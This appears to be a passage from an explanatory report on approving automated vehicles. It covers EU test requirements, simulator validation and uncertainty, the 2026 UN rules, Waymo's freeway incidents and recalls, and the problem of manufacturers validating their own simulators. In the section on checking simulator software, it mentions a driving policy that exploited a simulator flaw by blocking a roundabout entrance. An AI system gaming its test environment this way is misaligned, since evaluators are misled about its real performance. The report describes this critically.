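| Situation | What the tests include |
|---|---|
| Intersections | T-junctions and crossroads, with and without traffic lights, and with different rights of way |
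| Roundabouts | Driving with and without a vehicle ahead, and with and without others approaching or passing |
| Merging where a lane ends | Moving into free and occupied lanes, with vehicles approaching from behind or driving alongside |
| Joining a motorway | Vehicles approaching from behind at different speeds, including a motorcycle, and a line of vehicles in the next lane |

The tests at intersections and roundabouts take place on real roads, while those for merging at the end of a lane take place on a test track. A manufacturer can't use a good result at intersections in place of a roundabout test.

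The regulation also sets different gap requirements for different roads. When an automated vehicle turns into a road or crosses it, traffic with priority shouldn't normally have to brake. The regulation sets a minimum time to collision, based on a driver with priority who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, such a driver covers 22.5 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while stopping, or 60 metres in total. For joining a motorway, the regulation uses the lane-change limits from UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping.

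A simulated driver with no reaction time would need only 37.5 metres. A vehicle that pulled out 40 metres ahead could therefore pass a collision test, even though the driver assumed in the regulation would need 60 metres.

The list doesn't include the number of times a vehicle must repeat each test. A vehicle with a 26% failure rate could still enter a roundabout ten times without a mistake. The physical tests can reveal a serious weakness, such as the steering failure of pure PPO on the Delft ramp, but they can't measure a low failure rate.

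The manufacturer must also show that its vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A low crash rate at intersections therefore can't offset a high one at merges, although it could in GIGAFLOW's combined benchmark scores. Much of this evidence has to come from simulation, because the physical tests cover only a small part of what can happen within an ODD.

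### Making a simulator credible

Before simulated results can count, the manufacturer has to document the credibility of its toolchain, which is the set of simulation programs and models behind the results. The regulation requires evidence about the quality of the input data and the competence of the people who run the tests, as well as about the software. The main technical steps are:

1. Define the scope.
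2. Check that the software does what its designers intended.
3. Validate its results against physical tests.
4. Estimate the uncertainty that remains.

The scope covers the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits. The assessment then defines the conditions under which the manufacturer may use it. A simulator that is accurate for one road layout may not be accurate for another. If a manufacturer has compared it with real driving only at intersections, the comparison doesn't show whether its simulated motorway drivers make room for a merging car as real drivers do.

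Checking the software includes looking for programming errors, estimating rounding errors and searching for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. Jang and colleagues' policy exploited such a flaw when it blocked a roundabout entrance.

To validate a simulation, the manufacturer chooses scenarios and measurements, such as positions, speeds, time to collision or the moment when braking begins, and compares simulated values with real ones. It can validate the sensor model, the vehicle model and the complete system separately or together. The regulation gives no numerical standard for how closely the values must agree. The manufacturer sets the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

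A validated simulator can still produce uncertain results. In the earlier example of a merge from 20 m/s, suppose the manufacturer knows the acceleration only to within 0.2 m/s² and the speed of the motorway traffic to within 1 m/s:

| Motorway speed | Acceleration | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 55 m |
| 30 m/s | 1.8 m/s² | 58 m |
| 31 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 61 m |
| 31 m/s | 1.8 m/s² | 65 m |

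A simple sensitivity analysis, changing one value at a time, shows that the error in speed matters more than the error in acceleration. Combining the errors gives the range of possible results. The regulation requires safety margins that depend on this uncertainty, so a cautious manufacturer would accept a simulated merge only if the gap was at least 65 metres.

Manufacturers also have to consider errors in the structure of the model, for example by comparing different models of driver behaviour. They should distinguish variation that they can only estimate from uncertainty that they can reduce by collecting data. Some drivers will always react more slowly than others, however much data a manufacturer collects. But if a manufacturer doesn't know how often drivers on a certain motorway make room, it can measure that.

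All this goes into a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and can choose to carry out its own physical tests of the complete toolchain.

### The UN rules in late 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments agree on common vehicle standards. In June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, with the same technical requirements but different legal standing.

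One is a global technical regulation, which countries apply through their own laws. The forum established it on 24 June, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained.

The UN regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals was still a draft in late November 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July. It becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which doesn't fit the UN regulation's timetable.

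Both sets of rules expect manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. A June amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

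*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft global regulation relied on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The safety case for a robotaxi that joins motorways might claim that the vehicle leaves other drivers enough time to react. Simulated merges could support that claim, track tests could support the simulator's model of the car, and recordings of real traffic could support its model of other drivers. If any of this evidence is weak, an assessor can see which part of the argument depends on it, which an overall score would not show.

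Regulators haven't settled the details of how to judge simulation evidence. GlobalAutoRegs describes a workshop on whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. The open issues included the qualifications authorities need, levels of credibility, and how to deal with uncertainty and safety margins. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework.

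### Waymo's road record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far more driverless experience than any research group in the transfer experiments. It reported 170 million autonomous miles and 500,000 trips a week in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

The company also claimed 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers on the routes where it operates, a reduction of about 92%. But Libertatea's *Waymo cheamă în service 4.000 de robotaxi-uri din cauza problemelor pe autostradă*, a Romanian newspaper article based partly on US filings, applies the factor of 13 to serious or fatal crashes. Those are much rarer than injury-causing crashes in general, so the two claims are not equivalent.

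Neither version can establish a 13-fold reduction in deaths alone, because at the average US rate human drivers would cause only about two deaths in 170 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Each report also gives a single figure for all of Waymo's driving, most of which took place before its public freeway service began in November 2025. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how safely the cars join and leave freeways.

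### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's extension from city streets to freeways changed its ODD by adding faster traffic and regular merging, but the failures that interrupted the service involved closed roads. The table combines accounts from Libertatea, Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, an Associated Press report, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

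| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo starts offering freeway rides |
| April 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway sections in Phoenix six times, and Waymo restricts freeway driving there |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo stops all freeway service |
| June | Waymo recalls about 4,000 vehicles |
| Summer | Freeway service resumes |
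| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone in California |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past police vehicles that are holding back freeway traffic |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| Shortly afterwards | Waymo files two more recalls |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. By 17 November, the company had not said when it would resume freeway rides, although it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

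One of the November recalls covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic. Engadget reports that Waymo had already updated its software for this problem after a collision involving an officer directing traffic. An officer's hand signals override the lights and the normal right of way, so a policy that has learned who usually goes first can make the wrong decision at an otherwise familiar intersection.

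According to Libertatea's account of filings with the US road safety regulator, the freeway incidents in spring had several causes. In Phoenix, the software failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed. In the Bay Area, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. That last cause was a decision-making error, and a simulator test would probably need to combine a lane closure with another hazard to reveal it.

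None of these accounts describes the simulated tests that Waymo ran before it opened freeways to passengers. The simulator may have lacked such closures or represented them badly, or Waymo may have seen failures and judged them too rare to matter. Waymo's checks, simulated or otherwise, did not prevent the incidents, and similar ones occurred after the service resumed.

According to Waymo, the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not change its crash rate. A simulated test that counted only collisions would record them as successes, as would most of the transfer experiments.

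An average over all roads could hide the problem too. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* cites Waymo's statement that its cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 incidents in April and May amount to about one in 47,000 encounters. But the daily figure includes city streets, and all 13 incidents happened on freeways. The freeway rate could be much higher, and calculating it would require the number of freeway construction zones the cars encountered.

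Waymo's quickest remedy was to restrict the conditions in which its cars could drive (the ODD). After a car drove into a flooded road in April, Waymo again restricted the ODD. According to FOX Business, it immediately excluded more conditions in which its cars might meet flooding on faster roads, while it continued to work on a permanent fix. Such restrictions reduce the cars' exposure to a situation but don't improve the driving policy's ability to handle it.

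The EU's minimum tests include roadworks marked by signs and cones, and stop signals from police officers. A manufacturer seeking EU approval would have to show on real roads that its vehicle can handle both. But a vehicle could pass with one arrangement of cones and fail with another. Cars that handle thousands of construction zones a day would probably have passed a few such tests.

### Developers who validate their own tools

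Road tests alone can't show that an automated vehicle is safe enough before it goes on sale. The EU regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing on the road that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 vehicles. A major software update could then make the result out of date.

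Simulation can also cover situations that would be dangerous to stage, such as a merge in front of a driver who brakes too late. Engineers can repeat exactly the same merge after every software change, or vary one condition at a time. The EU regulation allows this use of simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or in traffic.

The main objection is that the company whose vehicle is under test also decides whether the simulator is good enough. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD), the target for acceptable risk, the scenarios for validating the simulator and how closely the simulator must match reality. The authority spot-checks the safety argument, but it "may not substitute its judgment" for the manufacturer's on the competence of the simulation team. The manufacturer also keeps its confidential safety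 analysis, although the authority can inspect it.

Even an honest manufacturer can end up with a simulator that makes its vehicle look safer than it is. Engineers have a strong reason to investigate a simulated crash that they think is a false alarm, because it could delay the product. They have less reason to investigate one of the thousands of merges that the vehicle passed. Over time, they would correct simulator errors that cause false crashes but miss errors that let the vehicle pass when it shouldn't.

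It is still practical to let manufacturers run the simulations, because they have the vehicle data and understand the software, and a simulator built by an authority would need validation too. The manufacturer also remains responsible for the system's safety after approval. It must report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before launch. If hard-braking incidents occurred in one in 10,000 simulated merges but ten in 10,000 merges on the road, the authority would have grounds to question the simulator, though only after the vehicles had been in traffic.

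An authority could find some of these errors earlier by requiring the manufacturer to submit simulated results for each physical test in advance. The authority already chooses the speeds, positions and other settings for these tests, so each one would check the simulator as well as the vehicle in cases the manufacturer had not selected.

Such a comparison would work best for the vehicle's own motion. On a track, the other road users may be soft targets or moving platforms, which can't show whether a real driver would make room. The on-road tests at junctions, roundabouts and motorway entries involve real drivers, but too few encounters to validate a model of how drivers behave.
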